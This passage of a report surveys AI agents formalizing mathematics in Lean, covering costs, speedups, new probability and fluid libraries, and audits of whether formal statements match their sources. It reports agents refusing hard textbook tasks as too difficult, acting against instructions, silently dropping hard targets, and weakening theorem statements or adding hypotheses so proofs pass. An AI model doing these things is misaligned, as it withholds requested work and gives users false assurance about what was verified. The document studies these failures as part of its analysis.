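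Other agents, against instructions, began to develop the theory behind a formula for counting domino tilings that the book mentions but doesn't prove. Three chapters ended up with separate definitions of the same kind of partition. One agent then wrote a shared definition, but about 8,000 lines already relied on one of the old ones, so the agents kept that one and proved it equivalent to the shared definition. Agents also lost time on a construction whose definitions were wrong.

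The team stepped in a few times to adjust prompts and request status reports, but deliberately did not study the proofs. They expect that better organization alone could cut the cost of the book by a factor of 3 to 10, to $10,000–33,000. A threefold saving is easy to believe, because the bill would have been almost four times smaller if the team had paid only for merged work and reviewing. A tenfold saving would also require the successful agents to use fewer tokens.

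### What 26 textbooks add

AutoformBot's library gives a better idea of how cost varies with the subject. The system ran for about a week on each book, and people sent at most a few messages of general advice a day. It formalized 2,855 of 4,007 target statements (71 per cent) and finished none of the books. Rammal and colleagues stopped each run when each new success began to take exponentially more computing. Each remaining statement would therefore take much more computing, on average, than those already formalized.

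The reported cost is 183 billion tokens, weighted by price so that an output token counts five times as much as an ordinary input token and a stored input token counts a tenth as much. The table converts this to dollars at an assumed 5 dollars per million weighted tokens, the input price implied by Meta's combinatorics bill for the previous Opus model.

| Book | Pages | Targets formalized | Estimated cost | Per formalized target | Per page |
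|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real analysis | 92 | 175 of 177 | $2,900 | $17 | $32 |
| Functional analysis | 176 | 68 of 72 | $2,800 | $41 | $16 |
| Number theory | 318 | 460 of 576 | $77,000 | $170 | $240 |
| Algebraic topology | 109 | 110 of 171 | $52,000 | $470 | $470 |
| Representations of Lie groups | 161 | 74 of 185 | $227,000 | $3,100 | $1,400 |
| All 26 books | about 4,100 | 2,855 of 4,007 | $916,000 | $320 | $220 |

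The averages are close to the combinatorics textbook's 200 dollars a page and 300 dollars per target, but the cost per formalized target varies about 180-fold within the library. Real analysis is cheap because Mathlib already contains most of it, while Lie group representations are expensive largely because the agents had to build so much of the background first. The average of 220 dollars a page could therefore be far too low for a subject with large gaps in Mathlib.

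Rammal and colleagues describe some of the ways agents wasted effort. Workers repeatedly tried the same failing proof strategy. Some refused to begin tasks that needed a lot of new background, such as differential forms on curved spaces, on the grounds that they would be too difficult. The orchestrator also got worse over a long run as its record of earlier work filled up, and it sometimes silently stopped assigning hard targets.

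### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Anthropic reports that its agents on the Fermat run had some early success but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab, a Columbia University lab, says this happened because the agents had no shared dependency graph, and that they also duplicated one another's work as a result.

The team then moved to Prove2Me, an online platform that researchers at Columbia and two other universities had developed. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary Lean projects are hard to share among many agents. Changing one file forces Lean to recompile every file that depends on it, even if only a proof has changed. Agents editing the same files also interfere with each other.

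Prove2Me avoids both problems by storing statements and proofs separately. Nobody can edit a statement once it is published. A proof may use any other statement on the platform, even an unproved one. When agents have proved everything a theorem relies on, the platform marks the theorem as proved too. An agent can therefore work on one lemma without compiling the rest of the project, and there is no merge queue. Each statement also has a plain-language description, so agents can search for results to reuse.

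The successful run started early on 7 August 2026 and used an internal Anthropic research model. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities, but wrote no other Lean and no mathematics. The Claude agents wrote the intermediate statements and proved them, usually after other agents had checked that they were true. They also adapted 106 files from two earlier human projects, one of them Buzzard's.

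By the second day the agents had proved about 2,100 theorems, and by the sixth more than 10,000. At 10 pm on 17 August an agent proved the last open statement, and the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 small supporting lemmas.

A mark on the platform means only that each proof is valid if the statements it uses are true. So the next morning the team recompiled every theorem outside the platform, and the day after, they built the whole proof as a single project. Two independent checking programs also accepted it.

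Anthropic published no price, but reported about six billion output tokens. The combinatorics bill works out to 25 dollars per million output tokens, and at that rate the output alone would cost 150,000 dollars. Output made up 14 per cent of the cost of the combinatorics run, and the same share here would give a total of about 1.1 million dollars. This is a rough guess, because the model was different and Prove2Me may have reduced the amount of reading.

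The Fermat run also appears to have used output tokens more efficiently. It used about 460 per line of code, compared with 4,300 in the combinatorics run, but copied and automatically generated lines exaggerate the improvement.

Small runs on Prove2Me have cost very little. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes, in three days. Chen and colleagues list two projects based on applied textbooks:

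- Six agents on two subscriptions wrote 151,000 lines on bandit algorithms, a branch of learning theory, in 13 days. The subscriptions cost about 400 dollars.
- Four agents on one subscription wrote 17,000 lines on linear optimization in a week, for about 200 dollars.

Chen and colleagues warn against comparing these fees with metered bills. A project on the platform also covers only the goals its human organizer selects, which may be much less than a whole book.

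### The agents' forecasts of their own work

Anthropic's day-by-day account of the Fermat run includes several forecasts by the agents. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents estimated in their shared plan that the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, one of the main ingredients, would take "1–3 weeks". That afternoon they revised this to between a few days and about a week. They finished the argument at about 9:40 that evening.

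On the tenth day, an agent took two hours and sixteen minutes to finish a step that another agent had estimated would take weeks. It explained that a proof it had written earlier already contained most of the difficult part. The agents had also estimated that Ribet's level-lowering theorem would take months, but they proved the case they needed within the eleven days.

Some estimates were too low. One agent estimated that a lemma would take "days", but another then noticed that the proof would need Ribet's theorem, a major dependency the first had overlooked.

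The long estimates would have been reasonable for people doing the work, and the model may have learned them from human accounts of similar work. Claude chose most of the published excerpts as important or notable moments, so they probably include more surprises than a random sample would. They show that an agent's forecast can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but not how often this happens.

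### Buzzard's project and the finished code

Buzzard's project has a budget of £1 million for October 2024 to September 2029. Buzzard writes on his blog, Xena, that Claude's proof achieves some of the project's aims and goes further than he had promised. He had promised only to reduce the theorem to results known by the 1980s.

Buzzard still aims to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to create a document in which people can explore the modern proof, which takes a different route from Claude's. He also wonders whether Anthropic spent more than his million-pound grant. At around 1.3 dollars to the pound, the grant is slightly larger than the upper estimate above and almost nine times the lower one.

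Claude's code cannot replace the planned additions to Mathlib. It takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, and a full build takes almost six hours on a 96-core machine. In an assessment that Anthropic published with the proof, Claude wrote that Mathlib would not accept the code as it stands because over 900 files exceed Mathlib's length limit, the code has no comments, and its major theorems are too specialized.

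Much of the bulk comes from the agents proving each theorem in isolation, which let many of them work at once but produced a poor library. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and about a fifth of the lines are copies.

The code also takes a lot of work to maintain. When the team moved it to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib, 26 per cent of the proof files changed, and 19 per cent needed individual repair. Claude suggested that people could use the files as a worked reference while writing proper versions for Mathlib. That would still take human time, and Mathlib already had more than 2,600 contributions waiting in mid-2026.

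### Three meanings of "speedup"

A speedup is the calendar time, labour or money that people would need for a task, divided by the amount the AI run uses. Its size depends on which of the three one measures.

The combinatorics textbook is the easiest case to work through, although no human team has formalized it for comparison. At the human rates reported earlier, between a page a day and a page a week, its 500 pages would take one person 500 to 2,500 working days. In the table below, the low cost is based on Hales's outsourced price of 150 dollars a page, and the high cost on an assumed rate of a page a week at 2,000 dollars. The labour figure is based on the assumption that a person spends 15 minutes checking each of the 340 target statements, or 85 hours in total. Gloeckle and colleagues only spot-checked their target statements.

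| Measure | People | AI run | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time, compared with one person | 2–10 years | 1 week | 100–500 |
| Calendar time, compared with ten people | 10–50 weeks | 1 week | 10–50 |
| Labour | 500–2,500 days | 11 days | 50–240 |
| Money | $75,000–$1,000,000 | $100,000 | 0.75–10 |

On these figures, the run could be 500 times faster than people but slightly more expensive. Gloeckle and colleagues conclude that it costs no more than human experts would, which is plausible at ordinary professional wages but not at Hales's price. The labour figure leaves out the time they spent building the system, though that time can be spread over later books.

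No single multiplier can cover all three measures, because they can change independently. A cheaper model, for example, does not reduce the time a person needs to read the statements. Even at 15 minutes per statement, that reading would take longer than the agents took to write the proofs.

For Fermat's Last Theorem, dividing the five years of Buzzard's project by the eleven days of Claude's run gives a calendar speedup of 166. But Buzzard's project promised a weaker theorem along with a better library, and Claude reused some of the project's files. If the rough cost estimates are right, Buzzard's project would cost between about 1 and 9 times as much as Claude's run. The labour saving can't be estimated because Anthropic did not publish the hours its staff spent on the run.

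A large speedup on one stage can also make little difference to a whole project. If the sphere packing team would have needed two more years without Gauss, then Gauss completed the last stage about 146 times as fast. The whole project still took almost two years instead of almost four, a speedup of about 2. Faster proving would not have shortened the time people had already spent on definitions and planning.

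## AI formalization of analysis, probability and fluid equations

Most of the AI runs with published costs formalized algebra, combinatorics or number theory, but safety proofs mainly need analysis and probability. Results from 2026 suggest that AI systems can formalize a single theorem in analysis or probability at least as fast as one in those other subjects. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a model took 17 hours to formalize and verify a new proof about fluid flow. Reusable libraries have grown less evenly. The best one for stochastic calculus still lacks a few things the noisy tank needs, and each fluid proof settles only one question.

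### A probability textbook

Kenneth Shum, who teaches at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, has been using AI agents to formalize an undergraduate probability textbook he wrote. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* lists 81 definitions, 127 theorems, 107 examples and 134 problems in the book's 14 chapters, which run from integration to the central limit theorem. Shum has not finished the examples and problems, which make up just over half of these items. The paper gives no hours, cost or line count, so it can't be used to measure speed, but it shows what kind of work the subject required.

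Much of the work was connecting the book to what Mathlib already had. One example is the strong law of large numbers, under which the average of repeated independent measurements converges to the expected value. Mathlib's version requires only that each pair of measurements be independent, while the book's requires all of them to be jointly independent. Shum proved a "bridge" lemma that derives the book's version from Mathlib's. Another bridge shows that the book's step-by-step definition of the integral agrees with Mathlib's more abstract one, so Mathlib's convergence theorem applied directly.

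Some things had to be built from scratch, including the classical Riemann–Stieltjes integral, which the book uses for calculations. Mathlib had only a measure-theoretic counterpart. The Riemann–Stieltjes integral of a function f adds up values of f, each weighted by how much a second function α changes over a small interval. If α(x) is the probability that a random quantity is at most x, the integral is the expected value of f.

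While working on this integral, an AI agent found an error in the book. According to Theorem 1.2, a function f that is integrable from a to c and from c to b is also integrable from a to b. This can fail when f and α both jump at c. Each half then contains only one of the jumps, but a small interval straddling c contains both, and the sum depends on where in that interval one evaluates f. The book rules this out with an assumption made elsewhere but not included in the theorem.

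Another problem arose because a Lean function must return a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns 0 to an expectation that does not exist. Shum's first formula for the variance compiled without requiring the mean and variance to exist, and the repaired version requires both. Under the same convention, a random temperature with no mean would count as satisfying a safety specification that requires the tank's mean temperature to stay below 80 °C.

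### Coelho's library of mathematical finance

Coelho's library is closer to what the noisy tank needs, because option pricing uses the same stochastic calculus. In *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4*, Coelho sorts the main results by how closely each Lean statement matches the claim in its name. The July 2026 version has 330 results and the November version has 804.

| Class | Meaning | July | November |
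|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The Lean statement is the mathematical claim | 298 | 766 |
| Wrapper | Restates a theorem from Mathlib or the Brownian motion project | 18 | 18 |
| Reduced core | Proves something narrower than the name suggests | 14 | 20 |
| Placeholder | Nothing proved yet | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 330 | 804 |

More than 95 per cent of the results were full in November, but the share was lower outside finance. Coelho reports that 657 of the 666 results on mathematical finance were full. That leaves 109 full results out of 138 (79 per cent) on other subjects, including the general theory of random processes. Some of the results that were not full are harmless wrappers.

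The reduced cores are more serious. In 11 of the 20, the Lean code assumes the textbook conclusion as part of a definition, so the theorem only restates it. This is like proving the tank theorem by defining a tank as something that stays below 80 °C. These 11 include the general two-dimensional version of Itô's formula and five theorems on Markov chains, such as convergence to a long-run equilibrium. A safety proof for two connected noisy tanks could need the Itô formula, and one that divides the state space into cells could need the Markov chain theorems.

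A single noisy tank also runs into a limit. Coelho proves that a stochastic equation has exactly one solution over any period if its coefficients are Lipschitz, meaning that they change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the state. But the library connects this solution to an actual continuous path only over short periods T, for which

T × L_b + √T × L_σ < 1.

Here L_b and L_σ are the Lipschitz constants of the drift and the noise. With the heater held at 0.7, the tank has an L_b of 0.1 per minute, and L_σ is zero because the noise has constant strength. The condition therefore holds only for periods under 10 minutes, but the specification covers an hour. Someone could join seven shorter solutions together or use this simple equation's explicit formula. Neither should be difficult, but both are extra work that a reader would not expect from the theorem's name.

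The library grew from about 52,300 lines in July to 158,240 in November. About 27,500 of those lines come from two projects by Robert Martin that Coelho incorporated. Without them, the library grew by nearly 20,000 lines a month, compared with about 35,000 for Mathlib. This comparison favors Coelho, since many pricing formulas are elementary and Mathlib's maintainers review every contribution. Coelho had only a few other contributors and used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, throughout. The paper doesn't report hours or costs.

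Excluding Martin's code, both versions have about 160 lines per listed result. AutoformBot's 26 textbooks, most of them in pure mathematics, averaged 170 lines per target statement. On this rough measure, stochastic calculus and finance do not take more lines to formalize than other subjects.

Some of the July claims were wrong, however. One theorem was meant to show that option prices calculated in n discrete steps converge to the standard continuous-time price. It assumed that the n-step market offered no riskless profit for any n, including n = 0. Lean evaluates T/0, the step length for n = 0, as 0, which makes the assumption false. No market satisfied the theorem's conditions, so the theorem was vacuous, although Lean had accepted the proof. Coelho reports that someone found the error by reading the statement after all the automatic checks had passed, and fixed it by starting at n = 1.

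### The fluid proofs of 2026

The Euler equations describe a fluid without viscosity, and the Navier–Stokes equations add viscosity. A solution blows up if it starts smooth but the fluid's velocity, or how sharply the velocity changes from point to point, becomes infinite within a finite time.

Early in 2025 Lean was poorly equipped for such questions. In *Formalizing some fluid PDE theory* (Zheng, 2025), a thread on the Lean forum, Fan Zheng asked whether anyone wanted to formalize basic theory for the Euler equations. The mathematician Terence Tao replied that it would be premature, because as far as he knew Lean still lacked the Sobolev embedding theorem. That theorem turns bounds on averages of a function's derivatives into bounds on the function itself, and is one of the first tools in the subject. Zheng suggested using Hölder spaces instead, which limit how fast a function can vary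 between nearby points. He thought it odd that Lean had perfectoid spaces, a sophisticated modern notion from algebraic geometry, but not this.

By July 2026, uda-lab's *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean* contained proofs that the Navier–Stokes equations have weak solutions, both in all of space and in a periodic box. It does not show that the solutions are smooth or unique.

In early September, OpenAI's agents found a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up under a smooth outside force, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then formalized and verified the proof in 17 hours. According to the release notes for the code, OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the theorem covers every positive viscosity, both in the whole of space and in a periodic box. The code also includes a proof that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force.

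Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released their own Lean-checked results on the same day. They proved blow-up under a smooth force for the Euler equations, for flow through a porous material, and for the Boussinesq equations, which describe fluids driven by buoyancy. They had reached the Euler and Boussinesq results on 15 August and had a Lean-verified proof a week later. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that they held back a fourth result because its Lean verification was unfinished.

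Neither OpenAI's announcement nor its release notes give a line count, the number of tokens used for formalization, or a list of the estimates the model had to develop. The 130 billion output tokens that OpenAI reports were for finding the Navier–Stokes proof.

The theorem statements use fairly elementary notions. The Euler theorem starts from a smooth velocity that is zero outside a bounded region and has zero divergence, meaning fluid neither appears nor disappears. The conclusion is that the velocity or its first derivatives grow without bound, and that the maximum rate of local rotation has an infinite integral over time. The Navier–Stokes theorem for the whole of space also involves kinetic energy, the integral of the squared speed. The statements do not require definitions of weak solutions or Sobolev spaces, though the proofs may use them. The release notes list no library other than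 Mathlib, so the project must contain whatever fluid theory Mathlib lacked.

### How large a speedup?

Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimated how long people would have needed to do what OpenAI's model did in 17 hours. He started from the rule of thumb that a textbook page takes a 40-hour week to formalize, assumed that a research page takes 20 times as much work, and multiplied by the paper's 166 pages. The result is 132,800 hours, nearly 8,000 times as long as the model took.

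The factor of 20 is probably too high. Cook's total is about 66 person-years, more than three times the estimate for the whole Kepler project, even though that project's text was longer. At the Kepler project's rate of nearly 17 days a page, 166 pages would take about 22,000 hours, or 1,300 times as long as the model took. Without an adjustment for research pages, the ratio is about 390. These ratios compare one person's working hours with the elapsed time of a system whose size OpenAI did not report for this stage, so they do not measure savings in money.

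GPT-6 Astra formalized 166 pages in 17 hours, or nearly 10 pages an hour, while Meta's agents averaged 3 an hour on the combinatorics textbook. Astra was a much newer model than the one Meta's agents used, and it may not have followed the written proof page by page, since there is a dispute over whether the formal proof matches the written one. Even so, there is no sign in these figures that analysis is slower to formalize than combinatorics.

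Speed may vary more in other applied subjects. A commenter on the Computational Complexity post reports de Bruijn factors of around 1,000 for three AI-assisted Isabelle developments about Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and calls the bookkeeping for multi-tape machines painful. Proofs about the running time of a controller's software could require similar bookkeeping, although they would not have to use Turing machines.

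### Quantum Yang–Mills theory

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. OpenAI's Lean proof that the theory exists in four dimensions is the proof that outside experts have described checking in most detail. A committee of five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by the physicist David Gross, examined it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported on 3 November 2026, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

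Douglas and colleagues finished checking the submission by 25 November. They found that the theorem OpenAI first offered as a test was slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory is Yang–Mills theory, so they wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. In their statements of 3 and 25 November, they don't give the size of the code, how long it took to write, or which function spaces it defines. The only published indication of effort is that people who know the subject about as well as anyone took weeks to check the submission.

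### One theorem or a library

A library needs general versions of its results, but someone proving a single theorem can fix the number of dimensions, assume every function is smooth, and prove an inequality only for the constants that come up. The Kepler team similarly kept most of its lemmas narrow.

A lemma that bounds the temperature of a tank cooling at 0.1 per minute is enough for one safety theorem. But Grönwall's inequality covers the same step for any rate, and engineers can also use it for a battery or a reactor.

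| Formal material | How general it is | What a new user would miss |
|---|---|---|
| *From Lecture Notes to Lean* | Standard probability, linked to Mathlib | Finished examples and problems |
| Coelho's Itô integral | Random integrands that don't depend on the future and have finite mean square | Itô's formula in two dimensions |
| Coelho's stochastic equations | Any Lipschitz coefficients | Continuous paths over long periods |
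| uda-lab's weak solutions | One equation, in three dimensions | Smoothness and uniqueness |
| OpenAI's blow-up theorems | Particular constructed flows, in three dimensions | Bounds that hold for every flow |

General definitions are sometimes easy to provide. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* states the prize problem in Lean with definitions for any number of dimensions, although the problem concerns only three. Anyone can reuse these definitions, but they come with no theory, and most of the work would be proving useful facts about them.

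Blow-up theorems are an awkward source of such facts because they need only one example, in this case a starting state and a force that lead to a breakdown. A safety theorem has to hold for every starting state and disturbance that the specification allows, so it needs bounds for a whole class of solutions. Some of the code from OpenAI's agents may still be useful, because the proof presumably includes a uniqueness theorem to rule out every smooth solution for the chosen state and force. Engineers could use that theorem if it is stated in a general form.

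The reasons for publishing also favour narrow code, because a Lean proof doesn't need tidy definitions to establish a claim to a theorem. Computational Complexity describes Lean proofs as a new kind of time-stamp, with which mathematicians can claim a theorem before they have written a readable explanation.

Coelho has put much more effort into making code reusable. Before the November release, an audit removed about sixty parallel developments, including five separate definitions of the same approximating sum. The build now fails if the number of duplicate statements rises. Some of the early infrastructure has also moved into the shared Brownian motion project. Reusability matters for examples like the noisy tank, which relies on a product rule that none of Coelho's theorems about financial contracts uses. A project aimed only at those theorems could have left that rule out.

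### How far this fills the gap

Applied analysis does not seem inherently slow to formalize. Tao considered fluid equations premature for Lean, but about a year and a half later a model could formalize a major new theorem about them in less than a day. Missing prerequisites evidently did not stop the model, which either built them or found a way around them. If an organization needed a particular theorem about an equation and had a written proof, formalizing it in Lean would probably no longer be the main delay.

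The applied mathematics still to be formalized, however, is mostly general theory, and the fluid proofs seem to have supplied little of it. An engineer modelling a badly mixed tank needs the heat equation in a container of a given shape, with heat escaping through the walls. uda-lab's weak solutions concern a different equation in spaces with no walls, and OpenAI's theorem statements don't cover the engineer's case either. Probability is in a better position because Shum and Coelho set out to cover a whole subject.

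AI systems could also do much of the generalizing. Coelho's library suggests that a few people with a coding assistant can build and reorganize a large body of applied mathematics within months. But it is only one case, in a field that has well-known formulas and already had a foundation in Mathlib and the Brownian motion project. Anyone who tried the same for partial differential equations would first have to choose the basic definitions, and would find out later than Coelho did whether they were right.

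## Audits of whether formal statements say what was meant

Lean checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. In June 2026, an audit of numerical analysis formalized by AI found that about two in five formal statements differed from the textbook. After allowing for the audit's own errors, the share was probably nearer one in three. People still have to find such mistakes by reading, and the few records of how long this takes suggest hours per textbook item.

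### How a valid proof can support the wrong claim

Suppose an AI agent fails to prove that the heated tank stays below 80 °C, and adds one more line to the theorem's assumptions:

```lean
    (mild : ∀ t : ℝ, 0 ≤ t → T t ≤ 79)
```

The proof now takes one step, because 79 is less than 80. Lean accepts it, and the file contains no `sorry`. The theorem is true but worthless because it assumes almost exactly what it was supposed to prove.

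People tend to notice mistakes that make a statement too strong, because nobody can prove the result. Buzzard gives an example in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A natural way to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement compiles but is false and can't be proved. Mistakes that make a statement too weak aren't exposed this way, because they only make the proof easier.

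Famous theorems have some protection even against this. Many people know what the theorem should say, and a proof is evidence that the statement is right, since a careless misstatement of a deep theorem is usually either false or suspiciously easy to prove. Buzzard thinks this is by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups is correct. He has met no human who claims to have checked its definitions carefully.

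A safety specification is written for one machine, so there is no well-known version to compare it with. An easy proof is no reason to suspect the specification either, because engineers design controllers to be easy to verify. An agent told to produce a proof can succeed by weakening the specification, and people may then rely on a guarantee that doesn't cover the danger they had in mind.

### The audit of a numerical analysis textbook

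Numerical analysis is one of the subjects that safety proofs need and Mathlib barely covers. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) had AI agents formalize J. C. Butcher's textbook on numerical methods for ordinary differential equations. Of the book's 175 statements, the agents stated and proved 84, and stated another 12 with incomplete proofs. They covered more than 74 per cent of the statements in four of the five chapters, but only 35 per cent in the longest, which is on Runge–Kutta methods.

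The researchers then had an AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compare each Lean statement with the textbook's wording and the prose around it. The judge had to answer two questions:

- Does the Lean statement imply the textbook statement?
- Does the textbook statement imply the Lean statement?

If the Lean version and the book's version imply each other, the formalization is faithful. If the Lean version implies the book's but not the reverse, it is stronger than the book's, which does no harm. If the Lean version does not imply the book's, the judge marks it as different, unless several Lean theorems together cover all the cases.

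As a cross-check, DeepSeek also translated each Lean statement back into English without seeing the book, and an OpenAI model compared the translation with the original. Meek and colleagues also applied both methods to two earlier projects, Meta's combinatorics textbook and a set of analysis texts that a system called M2F had formalized.

| Formalization | Statements in direct comparison | Different, direct comparison | Different, back-translation |
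|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical analysis | 95 | 42% | 40% |
| Analysis texts (M2F) | 1,864 | 25% | 26% |
| Algebraic combinatorics (Meta) | 1,438 | 18% | 19% |

The totals from the two methods are close, but the methods agreed on only 73 to 78 per cent of individual statements. The M2F figure is also less informative than it looks, because for all but 30 statements the judge compared the Lean code with M2F's own description of that code, not with the original text.

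Two of the researchers who knew Lean well re-graded 20 of the numerical analysis statements, ten that the judge had accepted and ten that it had marked as different. They agreed with all ten acceptances and eight of the ten rejections. In both disagreements the judge had misunderstood a Mathlib convention. For example, the book calls a matrix stable if some constant bounds all its powers. The Lean definition takes the constant as an input, and users can get the book's version by stating that such a constant exists.

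If four in five rejections are correct, about 32 of the 95 statements, or 34 per cent, differ from the book. This correction is rough because it rests on only ten rejections. Only 55 of the book's 175 statements, or 31 per cent, reached Lean in a form the judge accepted.

The table doesn't separate the kinds of error, but three recur in the re-graded sample. The most common was an incomplete statement. One of Butcher's definitions introduces three related quantities through four equations, and the Lean version defines only one of the quantities. In other cases the agents added hypotheses, such as a bound on a matrix's size or a requirement that it be invertible. The most serious error mathematically was restricting a parameter. The agents proved seven separate theorems, for matrices of sizes 1 to 7, where the book proves one theorem for matrices of any size.

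Only some of these errors endanger a safety proof. A weak library theorem causes extra work but not false assurance. Lean will reject an attempt to apply a theorem about seven variables to a system with eight, and anyone who uses a theorem with an extra hypothesis has to prove that hypothesis first. A wrong definition is more dangerous, because a specification can use it without anyone noticing the error.

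Meek and colleagues think the difference between numerical analysis and combinatorics plausibly reflects how much of each subject Mathlib covers. The comparison is confounded because different agent systems wrote the two formalizations, and Meta's included reviewers that compared statements with the book. If the explanation is right, formalizations of the applied mathematics missing from Mathlib will contain more unfaithful statements than formalizations of pure mathematics do.

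Human readers have sometimes been harsher than the AI judge. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes complaints from the Lean forum about Meta's later library of 26 textbooks. Jack McCarthy examined one book in which Meta counted 56 per cent of the target statements as formalized, and could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the results proved in the algebraic geometry folder were exactly those Mathlib already had. These complaints concern particular books and are not a random sample. But Meta relied mainly on AI systems to check faithfulness, so its count of 2,855 formalized targets is probably too high, and its figure for the cost per usable target too low.

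### Three errors and how they came to light

In the combinatorics run, Gloeckle and colleagues' agents defined the Bender–Knuth involution incorrectly and went on to prove lemmas about it. The involution rearranges tables of whole numbers in which each row never decreases from left to right and each column increases downwards. For a chosen number k, it exchanges how often k and k + 1 appear, while leaving alone any k directly above a k + 1. With k = 1, for example, the single row 1 1 2 becomes 1 2 2, and applying the rule again restores the original. Lean accepted the agents' proofs because a lemma can be true of the wrong rule. Correcting the definition then requires revisiting every lemma that depends on it.

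*Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents and human experts formalized a logic textbook. One of the book's inference rules lets you conclude that a property holds for every x if you have proved it for an arbitrary y. One of the rule's two side conditions is that y must not appear in the assumptions that remain. Without this condition, you could start from the true statement "if y is even, then y is even" and conclude "if y is even, then every number is even".

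This condition comes at the end of a long definition, and the agent left it out. Lean accepted the rule, and the project's earlier checks also missed the mistake. Later, agents repeatedly failed to prove a theorem about the system and could not tell whether the proof was difficult or the definition was wrong. A human expert traced the problem to the missing condition. Feng and colleagues report that in such situations agents tend to work around a faulty definition instead of correcting it, so the error spreads.

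The remaining case involves rounding, which matters for any controller that runs on a computer. Rounding twice can give a different answer from rounding once. For example, 1.49 rounds to 1.5 and then to 2, but rounding it directly to a whole number gives 1. *Autoformalizing Double Rounding*, a blog post from the University of Washington's PLSE research group, describes what happened when a programming-languages student asked Claude Opus 4.7 to formalize the theorems in a paper the student had written about when double rounding is safe.

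While checking the agent's work, the student noticed that it had added hypotheses to some theorem statements. When told to remove them, the agent eventually produced a counterexample. The paper had not fully defined a rounding method called rounding to odd, and the agent had guessed wrong about the unclear cases. The student corrected the definition, and the agent found another counterexample, for formats with only one digit of precision. One theorem did need an extra hypothesis, but a weaker one than the agent had added.

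When an agent adds a hypothesis, it may be taking a shortcut, or the source may be wrong. Someone who knows the subject has to decide which. A rule against adding hypotheses would have left the student's paper with a false theorem.

### Finding a proof and translating a text

Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalization. In proof finding, the AI is given a correct Lean statement of the theorem and may use any proof that Lean accepts. In faithful translation, the AI must translate a whole text so that every definition, theorem and proof keeps its meaning.

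The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. In a small experiment, ChatGPT was given an incorrect proof of this, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and was asked to write that argument in Lean. It instead returned a correct proof based on the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean code compiled, but that was no evidence that the written argument was sound.

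They found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's proof that Navier–Stokes solutions can blow up. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean results need m + 5, so they are weaker. Elsewhere, the paper bounds a term involving pressure by a single quantity that measures the difference between two solutions. The Lean bound also involves the gradient of that difference, and its proof avoids a published theorem that the paper cites.

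Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. Both of their examples are intermediate estimates, so the theorem as stated in Lean is still proved. But readers cannot assume that Lean has checked every lemma as the paper states it.

For guaranteed-safe AI, any valid proof will do once the specification is right. A library also needs faithful definitions and theorem statements, but its proofs don't have to follow the textbook's. An engineer who imports the weaker estimate gets the version with m + 5 derivatives, even if the paper states the stronger one, and Lean will reject a later proof that relies on the stronger one.

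### What a worst-case result implies

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their argument starts from a computer-generated list of all polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, with integer coefficients, in n and k other variables, where k is at least 9. Imagine a textbook that picks one polynomial from the list, pₑ, and makes two definitions:

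- nₑ is the smallest natural number n for which pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers.
- rₑ = 1/(nₑ + 1).

The book then remarks that (rₑ + 1)² = rₑ² + 2rₑ + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if nₑ exists. A faithful translator would have to refuse to translate the passage if nₑ does not exist.

The proof builds on the solution of Hilbert's tenth problem, which showed that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has whole-number solutions. Deciding whether nₑ exists is harder still, because no algorithm can do it for every e even with an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will eventually stop. Bastounis and colleagues make the problem arbitrarily hard by adding more layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition.

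The difficulty is easy to overlook because Lean fills in missing values. If pₑ is x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation always has a solution, so nₑ doesn't exist. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so the code compiles with nₑ = 0 and rₑ = 1. The same kind of problem came up in Shum's probability textbook with averages that don't exist.

The theorem applies to a translator that must give the right answer for every possible text. It does not rule out one that handles nearly all real textbooks correctly and asks for help with the rest. Human translators have the same limit, unless people can solve problems that no algorithm can. Mathematicians normally avoid the problem by proving that an object exists before they use it, and a project could require its agents to do the same. The seL4 team verified a working kernel even though no algorithm can decide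 whether an arbitrary program stops.

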